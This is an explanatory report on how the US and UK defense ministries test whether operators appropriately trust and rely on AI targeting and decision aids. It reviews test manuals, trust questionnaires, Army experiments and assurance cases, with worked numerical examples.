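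The boundary is hard to apply to mixed systems. The manual tells testers to expect several models in one system and to consider each of them along with their combined results, but it gives no procedure for a system in which one model is covered and another isn't. It also tells test planners to allow for "hallucinations", the false or nonsensical content that language models sometimes produce, although it excludes generative AI.

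The exclusion covers commercial language models on two grounds, one of which is that developers commonly use reinforcement learning to train them. The manual still contained the exclusion in April 2025. The June 2026 memorandum requires the department to align all its relevant policies with faster adoption. Officials could respond by either writing the missing procedures or loosening the existing ones.

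### Advice on comparing trust with performance

The Pentagon's advisory documents cover measurement in more depth than its binding ones. A 2024 framework for testing human-systems integration in AI recommends that testers compare operators' trust with the system's performance under different conditions. This is much closer to a calibration test than asking whether operators have confidence in the system.

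Trust ratings can show whether trust rises and falls with an aid's performance, but not whether operators trust it too much or too little. Testers can check this by asking operators how many of the aid's next 100 labels in dust they expect to be right, then comparing the answers with the true figure. Testers would still need to watch whether operators rely on the aid, because the students in Wang and colleagues' rifle experiment showed no significant link between believing an aid was reliable and relying on it.

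The framework also acknowledges that reliance is hard to observe in a test that requires crews to use the system. Tests commonly require this because a crew that leaves the new equipment switched off produces no data on it. Such a test can still show whether operators accept or reject individual outputs, but not whether they would switch the system off in service, which is the most complete form of under-reliance. One remedy is to run some sessions in which crews may use either the aid or their old method.

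The guidebooks concern developmental testing. The Department of Defense's February 2025 guidebook for AI-enabled systems covers behavioral tests, surveys and interviews. It also covers reinforcement learning, a type of AI for which the operational test manual has no binding procedures. In September 2025 the Department of Defense (2025) completed a companion guidebook for autonomous systems, which reviews Directive 3000.09 and other policies.

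In the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, the office responsible for the guidebooks says that the necessary methods and tools are still emerging and that many AI components are hard to test comprehensively. That is a good reason to put detailed methods in guidebooks, which the office can revise more easily than a binding manual. But because guidebooks aren't binding, a program can follow every rule and still ignore the best advice on measuring trust.

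### An imagined target-recognition aid

Suppose the Army wants software that marks missile launchers among the trucks in drone video, a task similar to those of the Pentagon's target-finding software, Maven. An operator accepts or rejects each mark, and a commander decides whether to strike. The manual applies because the developer trains the software on labeled images.

The program office first has to decide whether it is buying part of a weapon, because the same model, with the same errors, can fall under different rules depending on how it is used. If the software runs on a laptop and receives video from an unarmed drone, the office can argue that Directive 3000.09 doesn't apply. If the software cues the operator of an armed drone, the drone is a semi-autonomous weapon, and the directive's rules on testing, displays and training apply, but the senior review isn't required. Adding a mode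 in which the drone attacks whatever the software marks would make it an autonomous weapon, which needs the senior review before formal development and again before fielding.

The test strategy comes next and must include a "model card", a short document listing what the model can do, its limits and its measured performance. In a hypothetical early trial, the aid examines 1,000 trucks, 50 of which carry launchers. It marks 45 of the launchers and 15 harmless trucks. Its accuracy, the share of all trucks it classifies correctly, is 98%. Its precision, the share of marked trucks that carry launchers, is 75%. Its recall, the share of launchers it finds, is 90%.

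An operator who has read only the first figure will trust the marks far too much, because one mark in four is wrong. The aid also left five launchers unmarked, so the operator can find them only by searching the unmarked video, and an operator with automation bias will stop searching it. A test that seeds only false marks would not detect that lapse.

During developmental testing, engineers look for the conditions in which the aid performs badly, and the guidebook's methods can help them try it with users. Manual 5000.101 requires four sets of data. Developers train the model on one, tune it on another, and share a third with the testers. The testers keep the fourth to themselves and include conditions that the model hasn't seen, such as a new type of camouflage. The manual intends this independent set for judging the model, but it would also be a good source of seeded errors, because the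 aid's mistakes on it are real and neither the developer nor the operators have seen them.

In the operational test, soldiers from an ordinary unit work through the same mix of 1,000 trucks. To cover the manual's item on prediction, testers could pause the video before the aid responds and ask the soldiers whether it will get the next truck right. For confidence, they could collect ratings in clear and dusty conditions. For unexpected behavior, they could record which errors the soldiers catch and how quickly. Suppose the soldiers reject 12 of the 15 false marks and 9 of the 45 correct ones, and find one of the five launchers that the aid missed.

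| | Aid alone | Operators using the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Launchers found, of 50 | 45 | 37 |
| Harmless trucks marked, of 950 | 15 | 3 |
| Precision | 75% | 92.5% |
| Recall | 90% | 74% |
| Accuracy | 98.0% | 98.4% |

Accuracy has risen slightly, but the operators finish with eight fewer launchers than the aid alone because they rejected nine that it found and spotted only one that it missed. They also spared 12 harmless trucks. That exchange might be acceptable to a commander fighting in a city but not to one whose troops are under missile attack. The manual gives the test agency no basis for calling the result a pass or a failure. The agency could truthfully report that operators recognized most of the aid's false marks without mentioning that they rejected a fifth of its correct ones. The share of false marks they recognized is also uncertain, since they caught 12 out of only 15, and the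 true rate could be anywhere from about 52% to 96%.

The milestone decision authority then decides whether to field the aid. If the aid is part of a semi-autonomous weapon, the Pentagon's acquisition rules should require the program to document why the weapon needs no senior review. No one has to certify that the operators' 74% recall is acceptable.

Once the aid is in service, the program must monitor it for changes in the incoming data and plan for new tests. Suppose the developer retrains the model for snow and its accuracy improves, but it starts confusing launchers with cranes, which the old version never did. If the program retests only when accuracy falls, it won't test the new version, and operators won't be warned about the new error. For weapons, Directive 3000.09 requires testing after such changes to ensure that they haven't degraded critical safety features. A program would have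 to decide for itself whether operators' knowledge of the aid's weaknesses counts as one of those features.

Finally, the developer adds a language model that writes a sentence explaining each mark. This component is generative AI, so the manual's procedures don't apply to it. Yet it could affect operators' reliance on the marks more than anything else in the update, because a fluent explanation may persuade them to accept wrong marks as readily as right ones. The cautious course would be to repeat the operator test with the explanations on and off.

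### A smaller test office and a faster schedule

The Pentagon published the manual under Douglas Schmidt, then the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the director's office, DOT&E, to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior executive, about half its previous staff. He argued that it duplicated other offices' work and did things that the law didn't require. The services' own agencies still run operational tests, but the cut weakened the office that reviews their plans and reports independently on the results. DOT&E's annual reports provide much of the public evidence that Patriot crews remained poorly trained during tests from 2007 to 2017.

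The Pentagon's latest budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026). The Senate bill that Liang describes would make the office responsible for ensuring that autonomous weapons work as expected in realistic conditions.

Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 called for the department to adopt frontier models, the most capable ones available, within 30 days of their public release. It also created a board that can waive test requirements not set by statute. The board can't waive operational testing before a major weapon goes into full production, because federal law requires it. But it could waive the items about the user, because they are in Manual 5000.101, which is department policy.

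This is broader than the waiver already in Directive 3000.09, which lets the deputy secretary of defense set aside the senior review in cases of urgent military need, but not the directive's testing rules. Congress now requires the Pentagon to report each waiver of the directive within 30 days, in unclassified form and with its reasons (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026, *The NDAA*). (The National Defense Authorization Act, or NDAA, is the annual law that sets defense policy.) Because this requirement applies to waivers of the directive, it would not by itself reveal that the board had waived part of the manual.

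On 5 June, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), Trump gave Hegseth 90 days to update the directive and gave defense and intelligence officials 120 days to speed up the purchase of advanced models. The memorandum also calls for "rigorous" security and functionality measures, a national test range for AI and standard test methods. Officials must create a curriculum that teaches personnel about AI's capabilities and limitations. The test methods were due for White House review by early October, and officials may keep some of them classified.

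The memorandum defines reliability, robustness and steerability as properties of the system. Controllability, the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action, relates more closely to the operator. But an operator who believes a wrong output has no reason to correct it. Standard methods based on these four definitions could therefore test the system thoroughly without measuring how much operators rely on it.

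Congress has also ordered a slower process. The defense act for fiscal year 2026 requires a Pentagon team to produce a standard framework for assessing AI models by June 2027 and to use it to assess the department's major AI systems by January 2028. Basumallik and colleagues note that Congress set no performance thresholds and that developers will release new frontier models many times before the first assessments are due. A system must also have at least 500 users a year in the department to count as "major", so a targeting aid with 60 trained operators would not qualify, regardless of how many strikes it influenced.

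The Senate committee's bill for fiscal year 2027 would do more to help testers measure reliance. Liang reports that it would write the weapon review process into law and require systems to keep records of target-selection data and logic. It would also create a repository of failures and near misses. If those records also showed what the operator saw and did, testers could study reliance in real operations. Another section would have the Pentagon assess whether using AI erodes essential military skills, which operators need to notice errors. The House committee's version is less specific and leaves more to the Pentagon.

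### The argument over speed

The White House argues that earlier administrations imposed "undue bureaucracy" while competitors built and used military AI with little regard for human oversight. On this view, AI can protect American troops and make strikes more precise, so delay also harms people. Hegseth's strategy states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

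The delay caused by testing is a serious concern. Suppose crews make 1,000 identifications a month and get 85% right without an aid and 93% with one. Waiting for the aid would then lead to 80 more mistakes a month, or 480 over a six-month test. A slow test can also be useless because its results are out of date. If a developer releases a new model every three months and the test takes six, nobody will still be using the tested version when the report comes out.

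But the 93% is the score of crews using the aid, so officials can learn it only by testing crews. They can't infer it from the aid's own accuracy, since the operators in the truck example ended up with much lower recall than the software they were supervising. The case for fielding an aid quickly therefore depends on crew tests that the department might skip to save time.

Critics in Congress have focused on the pace of the rewrite. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Hegseth about the "compressed" schedule and asked what the Pentagon was doing to prevent unintended harm to Americans and allies. Outside government, *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from the privacy group EPIC, objects that the memorandum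 only "pays lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy law. Both critics object to weak safeguards in general, and neither proposes a way to measure whether operators can catch an aid's errors.

The critics have a stronger argument about accountability. Nguyen and Horowitz, in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, observe that the memorandum places responsibility for AI within the military chain of command. The Pentagon official who spoke to NOTUS also said that the operator and the chain of command, not the software, are responsible for the lawful use of an AI tool. If the department is going to blame an operator for accepting a wrong output, it should know beforehand whether trained operators can usually recognize one.

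Operators will learn an aid's weaknesses by using it, as some supporters of speed would argue, but they will learn slowly. Someone who judges 20 recommendations a day, five days a week, from an aid that is 98% accurate will encounter about two errors a week, or 26 in three months. A new version may then arrive with different errors. Operators also learn from a mistake only if somebody discovers it, and a strike on a misidentified truck may never be investigated. Patriot's history is also discouraging, because the Army repeatedly classed problems with operators as training issues that it could fix after release, then mostly did not fix them.

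A basic measurement can be quick. In the design with 29 operators, each operator judges 50 recommendations, one of which is a seeded error. At a minute per judgment, each would finish in under an hour, and the whole group could finish in a day. Most of the work is training the operators and collecting cases with known answers, but testers could reuse many of the cases for the next version of the model. For an aid that classifies images, this test could fit within the 30-day limit.

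The test would take place at a desk, without fatigue, enemy deception or a commander demanding an answer. Covering dust, snow and darkness separately would take three more groups of cases. Testers would also need to know the right answer to every case, which is feasible when the case is a picture of a truck but much harder with the language models that the 30-day rule was written to bring in.

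## The Pentagon's center for measuring calibrated trust

Manual 5000.101 requires testers to report on confidence between user and system, but gives them no method for judging whether that confidence is justified. In 2023, a year before the manual came out, the Pentagon set up the Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation (CaTE) under its research and engineering office to develop such methods. The Software Engineering Institute, a federally funded research center at Carnegie Mellon University, coordinates the work. The university's 2024 announcement, *SEI and DOD Center To Ensure Trustworthiness in AI Systems*, acknowledged that there were "no established standards for testing and measuring calibrated trust".

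The center started as a pilot with about $20 million, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon to launch pilot focused on ‘calibrated trust’ in AI*. Kimberly Sablon, the Pentagon official in charge of trusted AI and autonomy, planned to fund it through fiscal year 2024 and hoped for more money in 2025. Sablon wanted a consortium in which researchers, testers and companies would agree on how to measure trust and what counts as evidence that a system is dependable.

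A later briefing by Sablon (2025), in *Secure, Robust and Scalable AI/Autonomy*, listed four lines of work: a framework of metrics, experiments with soldiers, education for the workforce, and building ethics and security into designs. It placed the center among efforts the office would support "as funding allows". It is unclear whether the center is still operating in late 2026.

One of the briefing's slides is headed "Pushing towards Warfighter Trust", which is a different goal from calibration. A good test should lower operators' trust in a poor aid. *Developing AI Trust* (Razin and Alexander, 2024) warns testers against trying to maximize trust and points out that vendors have an interest in doing so. Sablon told DefenseScoop that trust evolves naturally when troops train together. That is probably true, but Patriot crews also learned to trust their system in training, so trust that develops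 this way isn't necessarily calibrated.

### The Army laboratory's six events

The Army's Tactical Behavior Research Laboratory, at Picatinny Arsenal in New Jersey, took on the center's weapons work. Its job was to develop standards for testing and measuring calibrated trust in AI-enabled armaments. Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems*, describe six events with 114 soldiers, most of them infantry. The main systems were an armed drone and a four-legged robot carrying a gun.

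| Event | Soldiers | What they did | When they rated their trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tabletop wargame | 13 | Planned two attacks without robots, then with those projected for 2030 and 2040 | After each scenario |
| Drone demonstration | 10 | Handled four drone systems, watched live drops and heard explanations of failures | After each demonstration |
| Virtual environment | 26 | Used a simulated armed drone and armed robot | After use |
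| Force-on-force exercise | 18 | Fought mock battles by day and night over three weeks | Before and after training, then after platoon and company missions |
| Engineering exercise | 23 | Used the robot and AI mission-planning software in platoon exercises | Before and after training, then after the exercises |
| Live-fire trials | 24 | Dropped training rounds from the drone (18 soldiers) or practiced with the armed robot (6) | Before and after training, then after use |

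Mezzacappa and colleagues report measuring both trust and reliance only in the virtual environment. Its design was also the most useful for testing calibration. The laboratory based the virtual terrain and scenarios on the wargame and included difficulties and errors that operators and machines had encountered in the earlier events. But the paper gives no reliance results, so it is not known how often the soldiers followed the machines when the machines were wrong.

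The live-fire trial with the drone came closest to testing whether trust follows performance. The laboratory divided 18 soldiers into three groups, each with a drone that succeeded at a different rate. If trust followed performance, the group with the worst drone should have ended with the lowest trust scores. The trial stopped when all three drones had broken.

Even without the breakages, the groups were small, with six soldiers each if they were equal in size. Comparing two groups of six has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 1.8 standard deviations. If soldiers' ratings on a seven-point scale typically vary by a point, average trust would have to differ by nearly two points. The robot's trial produced even less data because the robot malfunctioned, and only four of the six soldiers managed to align its sights and complete a round of practice.

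The wargame instead measured expectations, because the soldiers were rating machines that they had not used and that the Army might not own until 2040. Those expectations matter because soldiers bring them to training, but there was no performance to compare the scores with. The mission planner in the engineering exercise was the only software close to a decision aid.

Researchers also spent a month with soldiers before, during and after training and mock battles. They attached audio recorders to the uniforms or packs of commanders and operators, clipped cameras to operators and filmed from tripods. Researchers could use such recordings to explain why a soldier ignored a drone's report. The laboratory was still analyzing the recordings when the paper appeared and was counting on future funding to finish.

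### The soldiers' questionnaire

The published results are about the laboratory's questionnaire, not the soldiers' calibration. Mezzacappa and colleagues wanted a new questionnaire because researchers had validated the existing scales mostly on civilians and on young service members with little military experience. They also thought general questions about a system did not cover what matters in battle, where a weapon's mistake can kill the person relying on it.

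A major and a sergeant at West Point helped write the questions. Soldiers compared the AI with a "battle buddy" at tasks such as staying concealed, giving covering fire, guarding a flank and avoiding friendly fire. Some questions used a five-point scale, and others were true-or-false or asked for a short written answer.

The team then ran a factor analysis, which looks for groups of questions, called factors, that people tend to answer alike. If a questionnaire measures trust, the factors should make sense as parts of trust. Three of the four did, covering whether the machine follows the plan and works, whether it is negligent or dangerous, and how it compares with a soldier. The fourth contained positive questions about trust, but agreeing with them lowered the score on that factor instead of raising it. The team concluded that this version "may not be a clear measure of trust" and partly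 blamed confusing questions and questions that asked two things at once.

The small sample may also explain the result. The analysis used a total of 67 soldiers from three events, and researchers often want several hundred people for a factor analysis, so another group of the same size could show different patterns.

Even with better wording, the "battle buddy" comparison would measure only preference. A soldier may rightly prefer a comrade to a drone for guarding a flank and still believe the drone when it wrongly reports that the flank is clear. To measure that risk, testers have to give the soldier a wrong report and see how the soldier responds.

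### The guidebook on autonomous weapons

The center's guidebook, by Andrew Mellinger, Tyler Brooks, Christopher Fairfax and Daniel Justice, came out on 11 April 2025. It covers developing and testing lethal autonomous weapons that use machine learning and emphasizes "system trustworthiness and operator trust", according to *CaTE guidebook publication details and scope* (2026), a short research note.

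Another note, *CaTE Guidebook provides recommendations on discussing, designing, and integrating trust* (2026), describes the guidebook's contents as recommendations and observations drawn from emerging practices, metrics and tools. The note relies on the institute's own descriptions, which do not specify what measures the guidebook recommends for operators or whether it sets any limits on over-reliance.

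According to the same note, the center defines calibrated trust as a process in which people's interactions with a machine move toward an ideal state, where they trust it as much as its strengths and weaknesses warrant. This is close to Lee and See's idea, and it implies that testers must first know those strengths and weaknesses. But a process is hard to grade as pass or fail, so a program would still have to decide how far from the ideal its operators may be when the weapon enters service.

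Reliance on autonomous weapons is also difficult to measure because, once activated, a weapon may engage targets without giving the operator any output to accept or reject. Reliance then consists of deciding whether to switch the weapon on, where to let it operate and when to stop it. Testers could present operators with situations inside and outside the weapon's operating envelope and record in which ones they activate it. Activating it outside the envelope would be over-reliance, and refusing to use it inside would be under-reliance. But each situation yields only one or two decisions, so the test would need many more situations than a test of an aid that labels hundreds of trucks an hour.

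The guidebook has two companion volumes. One is a framework for designing human-machine teams. The other covers human-systems integration testing, the subject of the 2024 framework that recommends comparing trust with performance across conditions.

### TOAST and the Jian scale

Testers who want a ready-made questionnaire have plenty to choose from. Razin and Alexander count more than 60 proposed measures of trust in AI and autonomous systems. One developed with military testing in mind is the Trust of Automated Systems Test, or TOAST, which Heather Wojton, Daniel Porter and colleagues at the Institute for Defense Analyses published in 2020. Operators rate nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The statements form two subscales:

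| Subscale | What the operator rates |
|---|---|
| Understanding (4 statements) | Whether they understand what the system should do, what it can do, what its limits are and how it carries out tasks |
| Performance (5 statements) | Whether it helps them reach their goals, performs consistently, performs as it should, gives information they are comfortable relying on, and rarely surprises them |

Wojton and colleagues tried TOAST on a military-affiliated sample and a civilian one. In both, a factor analysis produced the same two groups of statements, a result the Army laboratory did not get. Scores also predicted people's answers on related measures. This is good evidence that the statements belong together and capture something like trust, but not that people with high scores rely on a system when they should.

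A tester averages each subscale separately, and a higher average means that the operator reports understanding the system better or rates its performance more highly. A single average across both subscales can hide which operator is more dangerous. Suppose one operator averages 6 for understanding and 3 for performance, and another averages 3 for understanding and 5.4 for performance. Both average 4.3 over all nine statements. The first operator claims to know the system well and thinks it performs badly. The second thinks it performs well but admits to not knowing its limits, and is more likely to be unprepared when conditions change.

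The understanding score is also self-reported. Hawley's complaint about questionnaires on Patriot, that new operators "don't know what they don't know", also applies when operators rate their own understanding of a system's limits. Testers can check that understanding by showing operators a dozen situations, including some in which the system is known to fail, and asking in which ones they expect it to fail.

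Jiun-Yin Jian and colleagues published the older and better-known scale in 2000. It has twelve statements, some expressing trust and some distrust. The *DECISIVE Test Methods Handbook* (2022), a guide to testing small drones in tunnels and buildings, uses nine of them, which people rate from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). The statements cover, for example, whether people are wary of the system or confident in it, and whether it is dependable or has integrity.

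The Jian scale covers feelings that TOAST leaves out, such as wariness, but only one of the handbook's nine statements, the one on familiarity, comes close to addressing how well operators understand the system. TOAST seems the better choice for testing calibration because it at least separates what operators think of a system from how well they think they know it.

The Jian scale also works poorly for weapons. Respondents who agree that the system's actions "will have a harmful or injurious outcome" are scored as distrusting it, but a soldier who trusts an armed drone to hit its target expects that outcome. This supports the Army laboratory's argument that general questionnaires do not transfer neatly to weapons, although the laboratory's own replacement needs more work.

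In the handbook's test, people fill in the scale after watching a video. This is reasonable for studying first impressions of a drone, but it shows how easily a tester can get trust scores from people who have never relied on the system.

### What has to accompany a trust score

When the Pentagon's AI office asked companies for new measures, it recognized that a trust score was not enough. According to DefenseScoop, its announcement required tests to provide enough data to judge "whether the trust in the system is justified given the evidence". The office also distinguished operators who are confident in a system's accuracy from those who trust it because they hope it will work. A soldier with no other way to see over the next hill might well trust a system out of hope.

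To judge whether trust is justified, testers need to measure operators' trust, their behavior, and the aid's performance under the same conditions. The aid from the first section labeled 160 tracks in clear air and 40 in dust. In this invented trial, operators complete TOAST after each condition and estimate how many of the aid's next 100 labels will be right.

| | Clear air | Dust |
|---|---|---|
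| Aid's right labels | 155 of 160 (97%) | 25 of 40 (62.5%) |
| Average TOAST performance score | 6.1 | 5.2 |
| Right labels expected in the next 100 | 95 | 85 |
| Wrong labels accepted | 3 of 5 | 11 of 15 |
| Right labels rejected | 5 of 155 | 1 of 25 |

The estimates show that the operators noticed the aid getting worse in dust but greatly underestimated how much worse, and they then accepted 11 of its 15 errors. A tester who had only the TOAST scores might conclude that the operators were well calibrated, because their trust fell in dust, as it should.

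In clear air, the operators estimated the aid's accuracy almost perfectly but still made the result slightly worse, since a person can know how often an aid is right without knowing which of its labels are wrong. They caught two errors but rejected five right answers, finishing at 95%.

The combination also helps identify a remedy. Suppose the operators had expected only 60 right labels in dust and had still accepted 11 of the 15 wrong ones. Briefing them on the aid's accuracy would be pointless, because they already knew it. They may have had no time to check, or no other sensor to check with, and those are problems for the designer or the commander.

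The timing of the ratings also matters. In the Army's force-on-force exercise, soldiers rated the drone after a series of day and night missions. If it worked well in daylight and badly in the dark, a middling score could come from soldiers who had noticed the difference or from soldiers who had not. Asking after each mission would distinguish the two groups, but it would also mean more interruptions.

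Performance figures from other conditions can't fill the gap. Razin and Alexander describe Patriot's testing before the 2003 war as a few intercept flights against aircraft, tens of passes by live aircraft and hundreds of simulated ones. Many friendly sorties in the war had features the tests had not included. Even a crew whose trust matched the test results exactly could have been badly calibrated in Iraq. Razin and Alexander therefore argue that testers must keep reassessing trust and can't examine it apart from the people who use the system.

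### Scores for the machine

Two recent proposals instead score the system's trustworthiness. Pomales and Charnetzki (2025), in *Measuring and Influencing Trustworthiness of AI Enabled Systems*, present a metric from MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the government. They prepared it for the Pentagon's developmental-testing office. The lead tester fills in checklists with the program manager's team before writing the test strategy. One checklist covers the program's detailed requirements, including whether end users helped write them, whether the software logs its activity, and whether users can report bad recommendations.

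The answers lead to advice on what to test. For instance, testers should test up to the hardware's limits if the program has defined them, and until the hardware fails if it hasn't. This could be very helpful to a tester who is new to AI. In September 2025, MITRE was still looking for partners to try it out.

But the checklists record choices made during development, most of them before any operator has used the finished aid. A program could complete every item and still field an aid whose errors its crews can't recognize. The briefing's definition of trustworthiness is even less relevant to whether operators can recognize errors. It comes from information security and concerns whether a system keeps data confidential, intact and available, so an aid could meet it and still mistake cranes for missile launchers.

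The Trust Calibration Maturity Model, from Sandia National Laboratories and partners, sounds closer to a measure of calibration. *The Trust Calibration Maturity Model for Characterizing and Communicating Trustworthiness* (Steinmetz, Naugle and colleagues, 2025) rates an AI system for a particular task on five dimensions: how well its performance is known, its bias and robustness, its transparency, its safety and security, and its usability. Each dimension gets a level from 1, where developers have not usefully addressed it, to 4, where they have studied it comprehensively.

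A high level for performance means that developers know how well the system performs, even if it performs poorly. The aid that is right 62.5% of the time in dust could earn a high level if testers had established that figure carefully, while an excellent aid that nobody had tested would get a 1. This is sensible because operators can work with a mediocre aid if they know where it is mediocre, and from level 3 on the bias-and-robustness scale, developers have to tell users the conditions in which to use or avoid the system.

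The model therefore provides the figure that operators should calibrate their trust to, but it usually doesn't measure whether they do. Operators A and B in the first section caught very different numbers of errors, but they used the same aid, so its performance and robustness ratings would be the same for both.

Steinmetz and colleagues first require testing with users at level 4. For performance, developers must measure how well users do the whole task with the system. For transparency, they must test whether users accurately understand how it works. A team's overall performance doesn't separate over-reliance from under-reliance, though. Steinmetz and colleagues also call level 4 aspirational for most systems and consider lower levels the right target in many cases, so a program could follow their advice and never test an operator's understanding.

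*Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (2022) proposes a scale of "trust readiness" for spacecraft that requires operator involvement earlier. A system can't rise above level 5 unless operators evaluate it directly. Its performance must be acceptable and understandable to an operator in simulation at level 5, and in an operational environment by level 7. But the standard is still what the operator finds acceptable, and the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado found the system's performance acceptable until they learned they had hit a friendly aircraft.

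## Britain's rules for dependable military AI

Joint Service Publication 936 (JSP 936), the UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), requires that confidence in an AI system match "the reliance placed upon it". This applies the idea of calibration to the institution as well as the operator. The ministry has no scale for scoring a system's dependability. JSP 936 covers decision aids of every kind, including the reinforcement learning and generative AI that the American test manual leaves out, but exempts search engines and low-risk office software.

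In JSP 936, "must" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. Much of its guidance on operators' trust is recommended rather than required. The cover note also describes the publication as an "ideal end state" in many ways, because many of the supporting tools are unfinished. Teams that can't yet comply have to understand the risk and plan how they will comply.

### Who approves an AI system

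Each use of AI gets an ethical risk rating, which combines the likelihood of harm with its severity. The rating determines who has to approve that use.

| Ethical risk | Who approves |
|---|---|
| Critical or severe | The second permanent under secretary, a top civil servant, or in exceptional cases ministers |
| Major | A body for the whole Ministry, such as the committee that approves investments |
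| Moderate or minor | The organization running the project, which can delegate the decision |

AI used in physical attacks gets special attention, but software needs a rating even if it isn't part of a weapon, as with a target-finding program on a laptop. The American senior review, by contrast, depends on whether the software is part of a weapon. Each major organization in the Ministry also has a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who must make sure that its projects have appropriate assurance. When a system moves from development into use, the receiving organization's officer must understand and accept the risk.

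The rating has a weakness when the operator is the safeguard. Teams rate the "residual" risk, meaning the risk that remains if the safeguards work as intended. Suppose an aid mislabels one vehicle in 50, and the team assumes that operators catch 90% of the mistakes. One label in 500 would then be wrong and go uncorrected. If operators catch only 25%, the figure would be one in 67. A team could therefore get a low rating, and less senior scrutiny, by assuming a catch rate that the scrutiny ought to check. However, the UK Ministry of Defence requires senior leaders to keep evidence for their decisions about risk, so a careful reviewer could ask what evidence supports the 90% figure.

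### What operators have to understand

JSP 936 comes closest to Lee and See's idea of calibration in its passage on training, which says users need training to "calibrate their trust in the system under different use cases and conditions". The training has to include unusual situations that strain the operator and machine together and force a return to older ways of working. This should help operators learn where an aid fails, but JSP 936 doesn't call for measuring whether they have learned it. It describes the training as "critical" and "essential" but doesn't use the word "must".

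The requirements don't mention workload or over-reliance. But the foreword promises to reduce the risks of "misuse or disuse", Parasuraman and Riley's terms, though a note below it says that AI helped to write the foreword.

One recommendation is that, where an AI advises an operator, the team should identify the operator's other sources of information to understand how much influence the advice may have, since an operator with no other source can only accept the output or guess. This would help testers look for automation bias.

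Two of Britain's compulsory requirements go further than the American manual's list. First, teams must write human-factors requirements with acceptance criteria. These could include a pass mark for reliance, but a team could also comply with criteria that cover only legible text and comfortable seats. Second, teams must involve users in testing, including after developers retrain the AI. Those tests would reveal a retrained model that had started confusing launchers with cranes, provided they showed users some cranes.

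Part 2 of JSP 936, which contains a toolkit for assessing ethical risk, may include more detailed measures. The public can't read it, according to *Supporting Resources*, a page accompanying a set of discussion cards on military AI.

### Human-factors standards

JSP 936 covers workload by requiring teams developing military equipment to follow the process in an older publication, JSP 912. The guidance volume of JSP 912, the UK Ministry of Defence's *Human Factors Integration for Defence Systems* (2024), lists workload, human error and situation awareness (a person's grasp of what is happening around them) among the things to model and predict. According to Ministry slides published by INCOSE (2016), a society of systems engineers, the basic question is whether particular people, with their equipment and training, can perform their tasks to a set standard under agreed conditions.

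A companion standard for contracts, Defence Standard 00-251, applies to every British defense purchase with a human element, whatever its size. GlobalSpec, which catalogs standards, notes that the buyer and supplier can agree to adapt how the supplier demonstrates compliance.

Under JSP 912, each human-factors requirement for a system needs a measure of performance, with a minimum and a target, and a proposed way to show that the system meets it. Where a requirement covers people and equipment together, specialists have to work out the people's share. Suppose a contract requires operators using an aid to get 95% of identifications right, and the aid alone gets 90%. The requirement would limit both over-reliance and under-reliance, even if the contract mentioned neither. Over 200 judgments, the errors operators catch must outnumber the right answers they discard by at least 10. Catching 15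 and discarding 5 would pass, but catching 15 and discarding 9 would not.

JSP 912 also puts users and specialists in design, training and safety in one working group, which must agree before anyone closes a recorded risk. The U.S. Army had made nobody responsible for combining such specialists' findings on Patriot.

The process has limits for learned systems. The Ministry acknowledges that its human-factors documents don't specifically address AI and that measurable criteria for human performance are hard to define. Formal acceptance tests also take place when the design is largely frozen, so a finding about reliance may come too late to change the display.

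In *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025) propose looking for such problems during design. They diagram each point where a person and an AI exchange information, then ask how the AI's output could be faulty and how the person could misuse or ignore it. In their invented example, an AI recommends a landing order to an air traffic controller, who can't understand it in the time available. The controller may accept the recommendation anyway or stop using the AI altogether, so the same fault can lead to either over-reliance or under-reliance.

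Larwood and colleagues suggest, among other remedies, monitoring operators for unusual patterns of acceptance. A sudden rise in acceptances, for example, could mean that a crew has stopped checking. The paper illustrates the method but does not try it on operators.

### An assurance case for operators who catch errors

British projects gather this kind of evidence into a safety case. The Ministry of Defence defines one as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. An assurance case has the same form but can cover other properties, such as reliability.

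Teams must analyze the safety risks specific to AI and add them to the safety case. JSP 936 requires them to test the AI across its operating envelope, including realistic edge cases, and to show that it behaves safely outside that envelope. They must keep separate data for independent checks. After an update, they must test old behavior as well as new, because a model can lose old abilities when it learns new ones.

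Suppose a team wants approval for an aid that classifies vehicles in drone images and is wrong 2% of the time. The team claims that, in daylight, trained operators reject at least 90% of the wrong classifications.

The evidence comes from a trial in which 61 operators each judged 50 classifications, one of which was an error the aid had made in an earlier test. Fifty-nine operators caught the error, which is just enough to support the claim with 95% confidence. Operators also rejected 30 of the 2,989 correct classifications, or 1%.

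These figures come from a trial, so the team also needs to argue that the trial resembled service. It might say that the operators came from ordinary units and used the final display, and that the errors were the aid's own and occurred at their usual rate. JSP 936 has a similar rule for the machine. If a team demonstrates performance on anything other than the final system, it must analyze, understand and mitigate the differences.

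A reviewer would then look for differences between the trial and service that could invalidate the argument. Perhaps operators had a minute for each image in the trial but will have 10 seconds during an attack. If a fifth of the aid's errors in service occur during attacks, and operators catch only 60% of those, the share they catch overall falls from 97% to 89%, and the claim fails. The team could run another trial at 10 seconds, or limit its claim to unhurried work. The limited claim would be easier to defend, but it would leave the Ministry with no evidence for using the aid during attacks, when commanders may want it most.

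Writing the case forces the team to state its assumptions. If Patriot's testers had written one, they would have had to state their assumption that crews would catch wrong labels, and the lack of evidence for it would have been plain.

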